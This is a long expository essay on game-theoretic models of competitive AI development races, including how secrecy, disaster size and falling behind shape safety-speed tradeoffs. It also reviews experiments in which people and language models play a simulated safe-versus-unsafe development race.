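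Faster safety research lowers both limits. If it advances at four-fifths of full speed instead of half, the limits fall to 1% and 10%, so a hazard of 15% a year would now rule out universal racing. If the hazard instead rises gradually from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances at almost full speed.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. Its progress adds no danger until it catches up, since only the leader's capability affects the hazard. If it slowed down, the leader would also have to wait longer and so would have less reason to hold back. The leader can pause or pace until the other firm catches up, after which both pace. But a leader already far above the safety threshold may keep racing, because a pause would mean a long wait while the danger continued.

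One of the paper's examples puts the leader on the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. Racing immediately is worth 0.345 times the leader's initial profit. Slowing down is worth 0.340 times that profit if the rival catches up and keeps racing. By the same formulas, it is worth 0.370 times that profit if the rival catches up and then paces. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. In this equilibrium, the less cautious firm gains ground but doesn't overtake the leader.

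### What secrecy does to restraint

A firm can keep to a slow pace because it expects that speeding up would make its rival race too. This threat is weaker when rivals don't see a system until it is deployed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that secretly races before deployment can build a lead that it keeps even after its rival responds.

The acceptable delay grows with the danger. With the made-up rates above and future profits discounted by 10% a year, the formulas imply that pacing can survive a delay of up to about three and a half months if the hazard is 3% a year. The limit rises to 16 months at 5% and nearly four years at 10%. Above 25%, pacing can survive any delay. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is moderate, because a firm that cheats then gains market share without adding much to its own risk.

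Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, track their internal systems. Tan agrees that reliable monitoring would calm a race early on, when it showed that a rival was far from deployment. But he expects it to have the opposite effect near the end of the race, because a trailing state that saw its rival about to win might rush to deploy an unsafe system.

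### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. He finds that cooperation would bring the most growth but that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) disputes the usual picture of an arms race, arguing that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

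*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, works out when racing stops being the best reply. Suppose that winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival −1, a disaster −9, and a world in which nobody builds superintelligence 0. If both states build, each is equally likely to win. One state's expected payoffs are:

| Who builds | 5% risk of disaster | 20% risk of disaster |
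|---|---|---|
| This state alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Both | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| The rival alone | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At a 5% risk, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a state would build only if its rival did. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and each state prefers mutual restraint.

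The game changes when the risk reaches

value of winning / (value of winning + cost of disaster)

which is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, in this example. The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence would fail unless the chance of disaster was "well north of 50%". By the formula, Ash's figure is right only if winning is at least as good as disaster is bad. If disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a risk of 1% is enough.

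A commenter objected that the gain from winning might be greater than the loss from disaster, for instance to a leader who hopes that AI will save him from ageing. If the gain were twice the loss, the turning point would be 67%. The dispute is therefore partly about what the people in charge want, which the formula can't determine.

The post is closer to Tan's paper than the titles suggest. If the rival is going to build, joining in is better than staying out by 0.95 at a 5% risk and by 0.80 at a 20% risk. The harm from a disaster cancels out of that comparison, as it does in Tan's paper. The two differ on whether a state must take its rival's decision to build as given. In a stag hunt, a treaty would not strictly need enforcement, but each side would need good evidence that the other was keeping to it.

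### When a state would pause by itself

Roussel and colleagues find that a large enough disaster can make pausing the best reply even to a rival that races. In their model, a state that pauses is not certain to lose, so it keeps some chance of a safe victory. With a safe victory still worth 1 and a safe defeat 0, but a disaster now worth −*C* instead of −2, their formulas give these equilibria at a decisiveness of 10:

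| Equilibrium | States equally capable | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, trailing state races | Never | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both race or both pause | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

Two equal states can sustain a pause once disaster is 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, but only if each trusts the other to keep to it. Once this ratio, *C*, exceeds 8.9, they no longer need that trust. When one state is ahead, the trailing state exploits the leader's caution over the middle range of *C* and stops racing when *C* passes 3.6. Restraint is also easier when the outcome depends more on luck. Halving the race's decisiveness lowers the thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2.

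Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see disaster as worse than they once did. They cite public letters, polls, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show whether any government thinks a disaster would be several times as bad as victory would be good. The dismissive remarks from Washington and Beijing in September 2026 suggest that those governments don't.

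### When danger takes away the careless project's advantage

A careless project's advantage depends on how large the danger is, how far the project shares in it, and whether anyone can see it. To see why, suppose the two systems in Tan's example are no longer equally safe, and the careful project's has an 80% chance of being safe while the careless project's has 60%. The careless project expects −350 if it deploys first and −200 if its rival does, so it would rather lose the race. The careful project expects −130 if it deploys first and −400 if its rival does, so it has a strong reason to win.

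The size of the disaster matters again when one project is less safe than the other, because a larger disaster gives the less safe project more reason to hold back. But that project has to know that its system is more dangerous. If it wrongly believes that its own system is 90% safe and its rival's 80%, it expects −20 from deploying first and −200 from waiting. Tan calls this extra incentive to deploy first a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster.

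None of this applies when the harm falls on other people. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms whose products harm the public but not the firms themselves. Suppose each year of work removes 63% of a system's remaining flaws, the firms discount future profits by 10% a year, and the first to release gets 60% of the market. By Qi's formulas, a monopolist would wait 2.4 years, but competition brings the first release forward to about 0.7 years, when the system is nearly 30 times as harmful. A company that fears a shared disaster might therefore guard against losing control of its AI but still be careless about fraud or misinformation.

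The effect of a limited accident, or "warning shot", also depends on visibility. Tan predicts that it would hardly slow the race, because it would only raise the estimated harm from a disaster, and that harm already cancels out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, an accident that raised both firms' estimates of the hazard from 2% to 5% a year would make pacing an equilibrium alongside racing, which had been the only one. Each firm would still need a reason to expect the other to slow down.

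## Why trailing projects take bigger gambles

In the 2013 model, skipping safety work always raises a team's score. A trailing project may also want uncertainty itself, because it will lose if the race goes as expected. It may do better with a plan that usually fails but occasionally succeeds by a wide margin. The leader wins if nothing unusual happens, so it has reason to avoid such gambles.

Suppose a project trails by 1 unit of progress, and luck widens or narrows the gap before the race ends. With a proven method, the luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation, or spread, of 0.5. The project overtakes only if luck narrows the gap by at least twice that spread, which happens 2.3% of the time. With an untried method that has a spread of 2, it overtakes 31% of the time, even though the method brings no more progress on average. The added spread would lower the leader's chance of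 winning from 97.7% to 69%. Even if the untried method set the trailing project back by another 3 units on average, the project would win as often as with the proven one.

Gambling to catch up threatens safety only if the untried method is also the more dangerous one. In this example, the untried method might be a new chip design that probably won't work but can't hurt anyone.

Suppose, then, that the untried method brings a 20% chance of a shared disaster, whether or not the project wins. Winning safely is worth 0, losing safely −*e* and a disaster −1, which is the usual enmity scale with 1 subtracted from every value. The project's expected payoffs are:

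- proven method: −0.977*e*
- untried method: −0.2 − 0.8 × 0.691*e*, or −0.2 − 0.553*e*

Gambling is worthwhile for the trailing project once enmity exceeds 0.2/0.424, or about 0.47. If the untried method were sure to win, an enmity of 0.2 would be enough. When the trailing project gambles, the leader wins safely 55% of the time and the gambler 25%, so the more careful project is still more likely to win.

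The project's willingness to gamble also depends on how far behind it is:

| Units behind | Wins with proven method | Wins with untried method | Gambles if enmity is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | Never gambles |
| 0.25 | 31% | 45% | 0.79 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 31% | 0.47 |
| 2 | Under 0.01% | 16% | 0.61 |
| 4 | Almost never | 2.3% | 0.92 |

A project that is level with the leader gains nothing from a wider spread of possible results. A project 4 units behind would run a 20% risk of disaster for a 2.3% chance of overtaking, which makes sense only if it considers losing almost as bad as disaster. Projects between these two positions are the most tempted to gamble.

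This pattern depends on the assumption that a losing project's system can still cause the disaster. If only the winner's system could, a project 1 unit behind would gamble at any enmity above 0.22, and that threshold would fall towards 0.20 as the gap grew. The projects furthest behind would then take the most risk, as the weakest teams do in the 2013 model when each team knows only its own capability.

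### Risk in contests and research races

Economists studied this behaviour in other contests before anyone applied it to AI. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, a model of two firms, found that the follower is more likely to choose a risky path than a safer one that needs the same effort on average. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gave conditions under which the leader in an endless research race chooses a safe technology and the trailing firm a risky one. He said this formalised the sporting intuition that the one behind has nothing to lose. Cabral and Anderson, in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, let players change the spread of results but not the average. Patient players took risks when they were far enough behind and played safe when they were far enough ahead.

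A trailing firm can also improve its chances by taking a different approach from the leader. If both firms use the same approach, a setback or breakthrough tends to affect both, so the gap between them changes little. If each firm's progress has a standard deviation of 1 unit and the correlation between them is 0.875, the gap has a standard deviation of only 0.5, and a firm that is 1 unit behind wins 2.3% of the time. Switching to an unrelated approach raises that to 24%, even though the firm's own progress is no more variable than before. If the new approach also reduces its average progress by half a unit, it still wins 14% of the time.

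*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) found that trailing firms choose a less promising path because it differs from the leader's. This gamble can be the trailing firm's best choice even though the leader tends to pull further ahead as a result.

In these models a trailing firm may gamble even on poor odds, but it can also give up. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models two contestants who each pay a running cost to stay in. Each can make steady progress or try a risky move. Success arrives at an unpredictable moment, and whoever is ahead then takes the whole prize. Liu found that the follower always makes the risky move for as long as it stays in, no matter how poor the move's average return. If it played safe, the leader could play safe too, and the follower would keep paying the running cost without ever closing the gap.

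A follower quits once it falls far enough behind. The gap at which it quits is wider when the prize is larger relative to the running cost, and it has no upper limit. A lead in AI is so valuable that projects could keep gambling even when they are a long way behind, although the cost of computing power would make them quit sooner.

The leader sometimes gambles too. In Liu's model, it does so when the follower is close to quitting, if the risky move has a slightly better average return than steady progress. By then the leader is so far ahead that it would probably keep its lead after a failure, and a success could end the contest.

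In *Two Ways to the Top*, a firm can use a standard research method, which costs more the further the firm falls behind, or a "crazy" one, which is less likely to succeed but costs the same at any distance. A single success with either method puts a follower in front. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy method.

Contests can encourage too much risk even when nobody is behind. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) models workers who compete for a prize and can affect both the average and the spread of their output. In the only equilibrium, they take excessive risks and make little effort. Hvide's remedy was to give the top prize to the worker with the most moderate output. An employer could do this, but nobody sets the prizes in a race for AI.

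### Fund managers and athletes

Evidence from real contests broadly supports this pattern. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) reports that Brown, Harlow and Starks found in 1996 that trailing fund managers increase their risk in the second half of the year. It adds that most later work wrongly assumed the leaders would not respond.

A leading AI project could copy a trailing rival's risky approach to protect its lead, as long as it could see what the rival was doing. The leader in a two-yacht race often does something similar, turning whenever its rival turns so that a change in the wind affects both. If the AI approach were dangerous, two projects would then be using it.

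Weightlifting offers an unusually direct measure of risk, because lifters must announce each weight before they attempt it. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Athletes in sixth place announced weights 1.8 kg heavier than they would have in first, which is half the usual increase from one stage to the next. The effect shrank below sixth place, and athletes below seventeenth took no more risk than the leader. This fits the idea that athletes gamble only when they have some hope of catching up.

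Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, studied biathlon, where athletes who ski faster just before they shoot miss more targets. This trade-off resembles the one between speed and safety in AI development. Athletes skied the section before the final shoot faster when more rivals were close, whether ahead or behind. In the paper's model, trailing contestants always go faster than their ideal pace, while leaders may or may not.

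These athletes mostly risked their own results, because a missed target doesn't harm the other skiers. Evidence closer to AI comes from simulated races, such as the one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and from how trailing developers have behaved.

### A race with three levels of knowledge

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait until they understand a technology or deploy it early and risk a shared disaster. The paper is marked as preliminary, and no journal version seems to have followed.

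Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3. In every period, each state sees the other's level, then either waits or deploys any version of the technology up to its own level. At the end of the period, each state below level 3 has the same fixed chance of moving up one level, so the trailing state may catch up.

More powerful versions are more likely to win. How dangerous a version is depends on how well the state understands it:

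| Knowledge | Deploys version 1 | Deploys version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Full implementation risk | Not available |
| Level 2 | Partial implementation risk | Full implementation risk |

Full implementation risk is the chance that a state causes a disaster by deploying the most powerful version it can build. Partial implementation risk is the lower chance of disaster if it deploys a version one step below. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology, so it can deploy without any risk of disaster, and it wins.

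Stafford and colleagues give a Cold War example of such a choice. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without asking him first. This made a quick defence more likely, but he knew it also raised the risk of accidental nuclear war.

Below level 3, an attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. After a harmless failure, the race continues. If both states deploy, the one with the more powerful version goes first. If the versions are equally powerful, a coin toss decides the order. The second state gets its turn only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. The payoffs are the same as in the catch-up example, with enmity between 0 and 1. Where the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues examine the one with the lowest chance of disaster, so their results describe the best case.

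### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

Proposition 2 compares a tie at level 2 with a gap, where the leader is at level 2 and its rival at level 1. Which is riskier depends on enmity multiplied by low-tech performance, the chance that deploying version 1 ends the race in victory or disaster. If this product is above a certain threshold, the gap is riskier. Below the threshold, the tie is riskier, unless the product is no more than twice the partial implementation risk, in which case there is no risk.

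Stafford and colleagues prove this for cases where partial implementation risk is low, full implementation risk is in a middle range, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. One of their charts uses a partial risk of 1%, a full risk of 11% and a 1% chance of moving up a level in each period. Suppose also that low-tech performance is 13%. The model's rules then give these results:

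| Enmity | Enmity × low-tech performance | Risk of disaster from a gap | Risk of disaster from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | 7.21% | 7.24% |
| 0.9 | 0.117 | 44% | 7.24% |

At an enmity (*e*) of 0.1, nobody deploys until somebody reaches level 3. If two tied states both wait, they are equally likely to get there first, so each has an expected payoff of −*e*/2. If one of them deploys version 1, it has a 13% chance of ending the race and avoiding that expected loss, but also a 1% chance of disaster. Deploying is worthwhile only if 0.13 × *e*/2 is more than 0.01, so enmity times performance must exceed 0.02, twice the partial risk.

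At an enmity of 0.5, the leader deploys version 1, which it understands fairly well, and the trailing state waits. If the trailing state catches up, both deploy version 1.

At an enmity (*e*) of 0.9, the trailing state deploys too. It uses the most powerful version it can build, so each attempt has an 11% chance of disaster and only a 2% chance of victory. If it waits, it will almost certainly lose, which is nearly as bad as a disaster. Deploying is worthwhile once 0.13*e* exceeds roughly 0.11, and the slim chance of catching up raises the exact threshold to about 0.86.

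When a tie is riskier than a gap in this example, the difference is only a few hundredths of a percentage point, while a trailing state that gambles multiplies the risk by six. The tie can matter more with other settings. In the example below for Proposition 1, where knowledge grows faster, a tie can carry a 9% risk when a gap carries only 4%.

A trailing state gambles when it hates losing enough and is strong enough to have some chance of winning. The more capable it is, the less enmity it needs. With a low-tech performance of 15%, it would deploy at an enmity above 0.74, but with 12%, only above 0.94. If its performance were barely above the full risk of 11%, nearly every attempt that ended the race would end it in disaster, so the state would wait at any enmity the model allows.

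Stafford and colleagues compare a trailing state that takes bigger gambles to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by taking a short cut. They think Britain would probably not sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, but Russia might. The leading developer may also become less careful when a rival is likely to gamble, because deploying a more powerful version first may end the race before the rival can cause a disaster.

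### Why other models fear close races

Roussel and colleagues instead find that states are most tempted to cut corners when they are neck and neck. In the 2013 model, two teams that know they are equally capable drop every precaution.

In those models, each side chooses only once, and a slightly riskier choice can decide the race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, tied states can wait for better knowledge, and each has a fair chance of reaching it first. Catching up also makes the state that was behind safer, because the version that carried an 11% risk at level 1 carries a 1% risk at level 2. An AI project that caught up by stealing a rival's model might gain the capability without the understanding, and a tie would then offer much less protection.

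Stafford and colleagues find that both of their propositions still hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. They give the example of the American military's rapid change from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. The propositions also hold with more than two states. With three, a single leader is safest when enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one trailing state can be the safest arrangement.

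These findings suggest that if a trailing power is about to gamble, other countries might make the world safer by helping it catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the trailing power gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against applying this too generally, because outsiders could easily misjudge the gap and turn a harmless laggard into a capable one. They think it may be more effective to build trust between the rivals or give both of them reasons not to deploy. In their model, lower enmity never increases the danger.

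Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, explore a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The bargain can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of dominance are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is the right size.

### When safer technology raises the risk

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. In Polborn's model, projects that halve the danger of their technology can cancel the whole safety gain by using it more freely. Under Proposition 1 in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a modest improvement can even make the world more dangerous.

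Stafford and colleagues prove that if two states are tied, with low-tech performance in a middle range and partial risk low enough, the chance of disaster rises with full implementation risk up to a threshold and then drops to a lower, constant level. Above the threshold, the states consider the most powerful version too dangerous and use the weaker one. Stafford and colleagues also find the same pattern in calculations for races in which one state starts ahead.

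One of their charts shows a race with a gap and an enmity of 0.3. Partial risk is 5%, low-tech performance is 50%, and each state has a 25% chance of moving up a level in each period. What the states do depends on the full implementation risk:

- Below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the trailing state waits and the leader deploys the weaker version. If they become tied, both deploy the most powerful one.
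- Above about 20%, both states wait, and if they become tied, they deploy the weaker version.

In the model, the overall chance of disaster is about 4% when full risk is 22%. It rises to about 10% if researchers reduce full risk to 19%, and to about 17% if they reduce it to 16%, because a state uses the powerful version sooner when it is safer. Once full risk is below 17%, neither state can become any bolder, so further improvements do reduce the danger. But even if the powerful version became as safe as the weaker one, at 5%, the overall chance would still be slightly higher than the original 4%.

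With an enmity of 0.6, the states keep deploying the most powerful version until full risk is just over 30%, and the overall danger peaks at about 33%. Safety research is therefore more likely to help when rivals are hostile, because they are already taking the greatest risks available to them, while friendlier rivals are holding back more and could become less cautious in response.

Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from deploying fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety might persuade governments that the weapons were good enough to deploy. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes delay sharing a safety result until it would make a large difference. Researchers could also work on the safety of a less powerful version, to give states a better alternative to the dangerous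 one.

The model probably exaggerates the jumps in danger, because states can choose between only a few versions. A developer that could loosen its precautions gradually might offset only part of a safety improvement. The model also includes no benefit from having the technology sooner. A researcher who withholds a safety result has to know that rivals are close to a threshold and would cross it if the result were published. If they have already decided to deploy, keeping the result secret only makes their systems more dangerous.

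## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

Because athletes and fund managers offer only indirect evidence about AI developers, researchers have had people, and later language models, play companies in a simulated AI race. These games can show whether players copy a rival's carelessness and whether falling behind makes them take more risk. They can't test whether carelessness helps a developer win, because the rules make unsafe moves faster.

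### When carelessness spreads by imitation

The game comes from *To regulate or not*, in which Han and colleagues model a race that takes *W* rounds at safe speed. A developer that always skips safety moves *s* times as fast and finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. Developers earn some income each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer loses everything with probability *p* if it always skips safety, and with probability *p*/2 if it does so half the time.

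Each of 100 developers always plays safe, always plays unsafe, or is conditionally safe, playing safe at first and then copying the rival's last move. Developers compare results and tend to adopt the strategy of whoever earned more.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose *s* = 1.5 and *p* = 60%, and score winning the whole prize at safe speed as 1. Payoffs are averages per round, so a prize won faster counts for more:

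| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Always unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The selection effect decides each race between a safe and an unsafe developer. An unsafe developer earns more than a safe one whether its rival is safe or unsafe, so others imitate it until everyone is unsafe and earns 0.3 instead of 0.5.

Unsafe play takes over in short races if its two payoffs add up to more than those of safe play, which happens when

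*p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*)

All developers would be better off being safe when the risk of disaster, *p*, is above 1 − 1/*s*. At *s* = 1.5, that means any risk above 33%, but carelessness spreads at any risk below 78%. With five developers in each race, it spreads up to a risk of 94%, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones. Making a disaster hurt the safe developers too doesn't change these limits, because a safe developer that has lost a short race has almost nothing left to lose.

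If the race is long enough, income matters more than the prize, and safe strategies usually win out. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races, because developers would be too cautious for their own good. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out any harm to the public.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) vary which simulated developers compete with each other. Unsafe play becomes much less common when a few developers have many rivals and most have few, but its frequency hardly changes when all have the same number. However, the simulated populations have 100 to about 1,000 members, while the frontier has only a handful of developers to imitate.

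### People in a two-player race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a version of this game on volunteers recruited online. Their main analysis covers 338 people, each running a company in a race against one other person. A safe move advances the company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5 steps. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

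Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and a tie splits the prize. The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out all their points from the race. The chance of this rises in proportion to the share of their moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A loser can't suffer a setback. Unsafe moves also earn more points immediately. An unsafe move earns 2.4 points against a safe move and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe move earns 1 and 0.6 respectively.

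Suppose first that players can only be always safe or always unsafe, and call the maximum risk *r*. Their expected points are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − *r*) | 68 × (1 − *r*) |

Two safe players are in equilibrium if *r* is at least about 0.52, and two unsafe players are in equilibrium if *r* is at most about 0.92. Either outcome can last between those values, a range that includes both the 60% and 90% groups.

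But if players can also open with either move and then copy their rival, always playing safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can make one unsafe move, play safe from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that rival runs only a 10% risk and expects about 99 points instead of 59.

At a maximum of 90%, the only equilibrium is for players to start safely and then copy their rival. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who does this stays half a step behind and never faces the setback. Over nine rounds, this player loses the race but expects 16.6 points, compared with 11.8 for the winning rival.

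### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the rates of unsafe play were 56.4% and 55.8%, respectively. With strong imitation, the evolutionary model predicts that unsafe play falls from 98% at the lower maximum risk to 2% at the higher one. The model came close to the participants' behaviour only when the researchers made imitation very weak and added frequent random changes of strategy. The researchers also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

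The researchers added the 10% group later, after the model indicated that a lower risk would make a clearer difference. This group did play unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in unsafe play is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

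The findings about rivals and race position come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing their hypotheses fail. A rival's unsafe move made a participant more likely to play unsafe in the next round. The coefficient of about 0.61 would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to about 65% for someone who had just played safe and was in an average position. This is the experiment's strongest evidence for a race to the bottom, but it weakens in a second analysis that gives each pair its own underlying level of unsafe play. In that analysis, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

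The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had played safe, each step of lead lowered the chance of unsafe play, with a coefficient of −0.30 (*p* = 0.048), which would reduce a 50% chance to 43%. The effect is significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. In the other, which leaves out each participant's first move, the coefficient is −0.24 (*p* = 0.11).

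In the same estimates, after both participants had played unsafe, the one who was ahead was slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The simpler versions, which average over both players' previous moves, also show slightly more unsafe play by the participant who was ahead, but the difference is not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives some support to the catch-up gamble, but only after a particular pair of moves.

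Winners played unsafe more often than losers, but this follows largely from the rules. A player's progress is the number of rounds plus half the number of unsafe moves. Both players play the same number of rounds, so an outright winner must have made more unsafe moves. Only the size of the gap depended on the participants. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reported a gap of 16 percentage points, or about one and a half extra unsafe moves in a race of average length.

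### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe play was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. People played unsafe 56% of the time on average. Most of the models are small, cheap versions, although the paper's subtitle calls them "frontier".

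The models also reacted differently to risk. These are the rates of unsafe play for people and the five models with published figures at each level:

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

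Claude Opus 5 was the most rigid, playing unsafe on nearly every move at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. People varied far more than any one model. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns, people produced all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but its moves depended little on its rival's last move, whereas a rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next.

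Adding a description of the company's executive to the prompt also changed the models' behaviour. Switching from the most cautious description to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Because a model's rate of unsafe play depends so heavily on how the researcher introduces the game, it is not a reliable forecast of how an AI system would run a company.

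The models may not have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues tested how well another model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood it. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17%. Pham and colleagues report no such test for the seven models in the main comparison.

GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano also played races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe play was 16% with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of companies, but the payoffs and prompt length also changed with that number, so the figures don't isolate the effect of competition.

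With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano played unsafe on 20% of moves when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. With the most daring descriptions, it played unsafe more often when leading or tied (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suggest that the copies that played unsafe most often had moved into the lead, so leaders would look reckless even if leading had no effect on them. The human data have the same problem. An experimenter would have to place players ahead or behind at random to test whether their position changes how they play.

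### What such games show about real projects

The human experiment shows that people often choose a faster, riskier option even when they could lose everything they have earned in the game. But the prize was only £2, and people may gamble more freely with £2 than with a company or a country. The experiment also had no group without a rival. Unsafe moves earned more points in every round, so some participants may have chosen them for the points rather than to win the race. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they kept the competition the same throughout, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play the race itself caused. Plans for Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, the project behind the experiment, also include tests of penalties for unsafe behaviour, rewards for safe behaviour and safety agreements.

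A setback in the game hurts only the winner, so a player can avoid it by losing, which would not work in a shared disaster. Suppose instead that a setback wiped out both players' points, and that two unsafe players together faced one risk rather than two. In the game with two fixed strategies, mutual unsafe play would then be an equilibrium at any maximum risk below 100%, because a player who switched to safety would face the same danger and also lose the race. The private risk may therefore make safety look easier to sustain than it would be in a real race. But a real disaster could do harm that far outweighs the prize, and people might be more careful if others would suffer too.

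The designers also fixed the speed advantage at 50% and left out luck and differences in ability, so a single extra unsafe move decides an otherwise equal race. A real developer might gain much less speed from skipping tests.

Role-playing games give players more freedom, but their results are harder to measure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which teams play AI companies and the American and Chinese governments. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. The companies generally ended up racing, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally.

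Leads were hard to keep in these games. Players very often stole AI models or algorithmic secrets, and teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. When one side fell behind, it often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Participants in experiments that offer only safe and unsafe moves don't have that option.

These accounts come from three facilitators who helped design the game and decided what happened when players tried something the rules didn't cover. They had standard written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Their accounts are a useful guide to what simpler games leave out, but they can't show how often real companies or governments would behave this way.

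## Safety work that also makes a developer faster

The laboratory races left no room for complementarity, because their rules made unsafe moves faster. To see how a race changes when some safety work speeds a developer up, suppose that a project's speed depends on its caution, *s*, in this way:

speed = 1 + 0.8*s* − *s*²

The curve is an illustration, not an estimate. The term 0.8*s* stands for the benefits of safety work and *s*² for its drawbacks, which start small and then grow quickly. The last column uses the 2013 model's rule that the winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

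| Caution | Speed | Risk of disaster if this project wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 10% |

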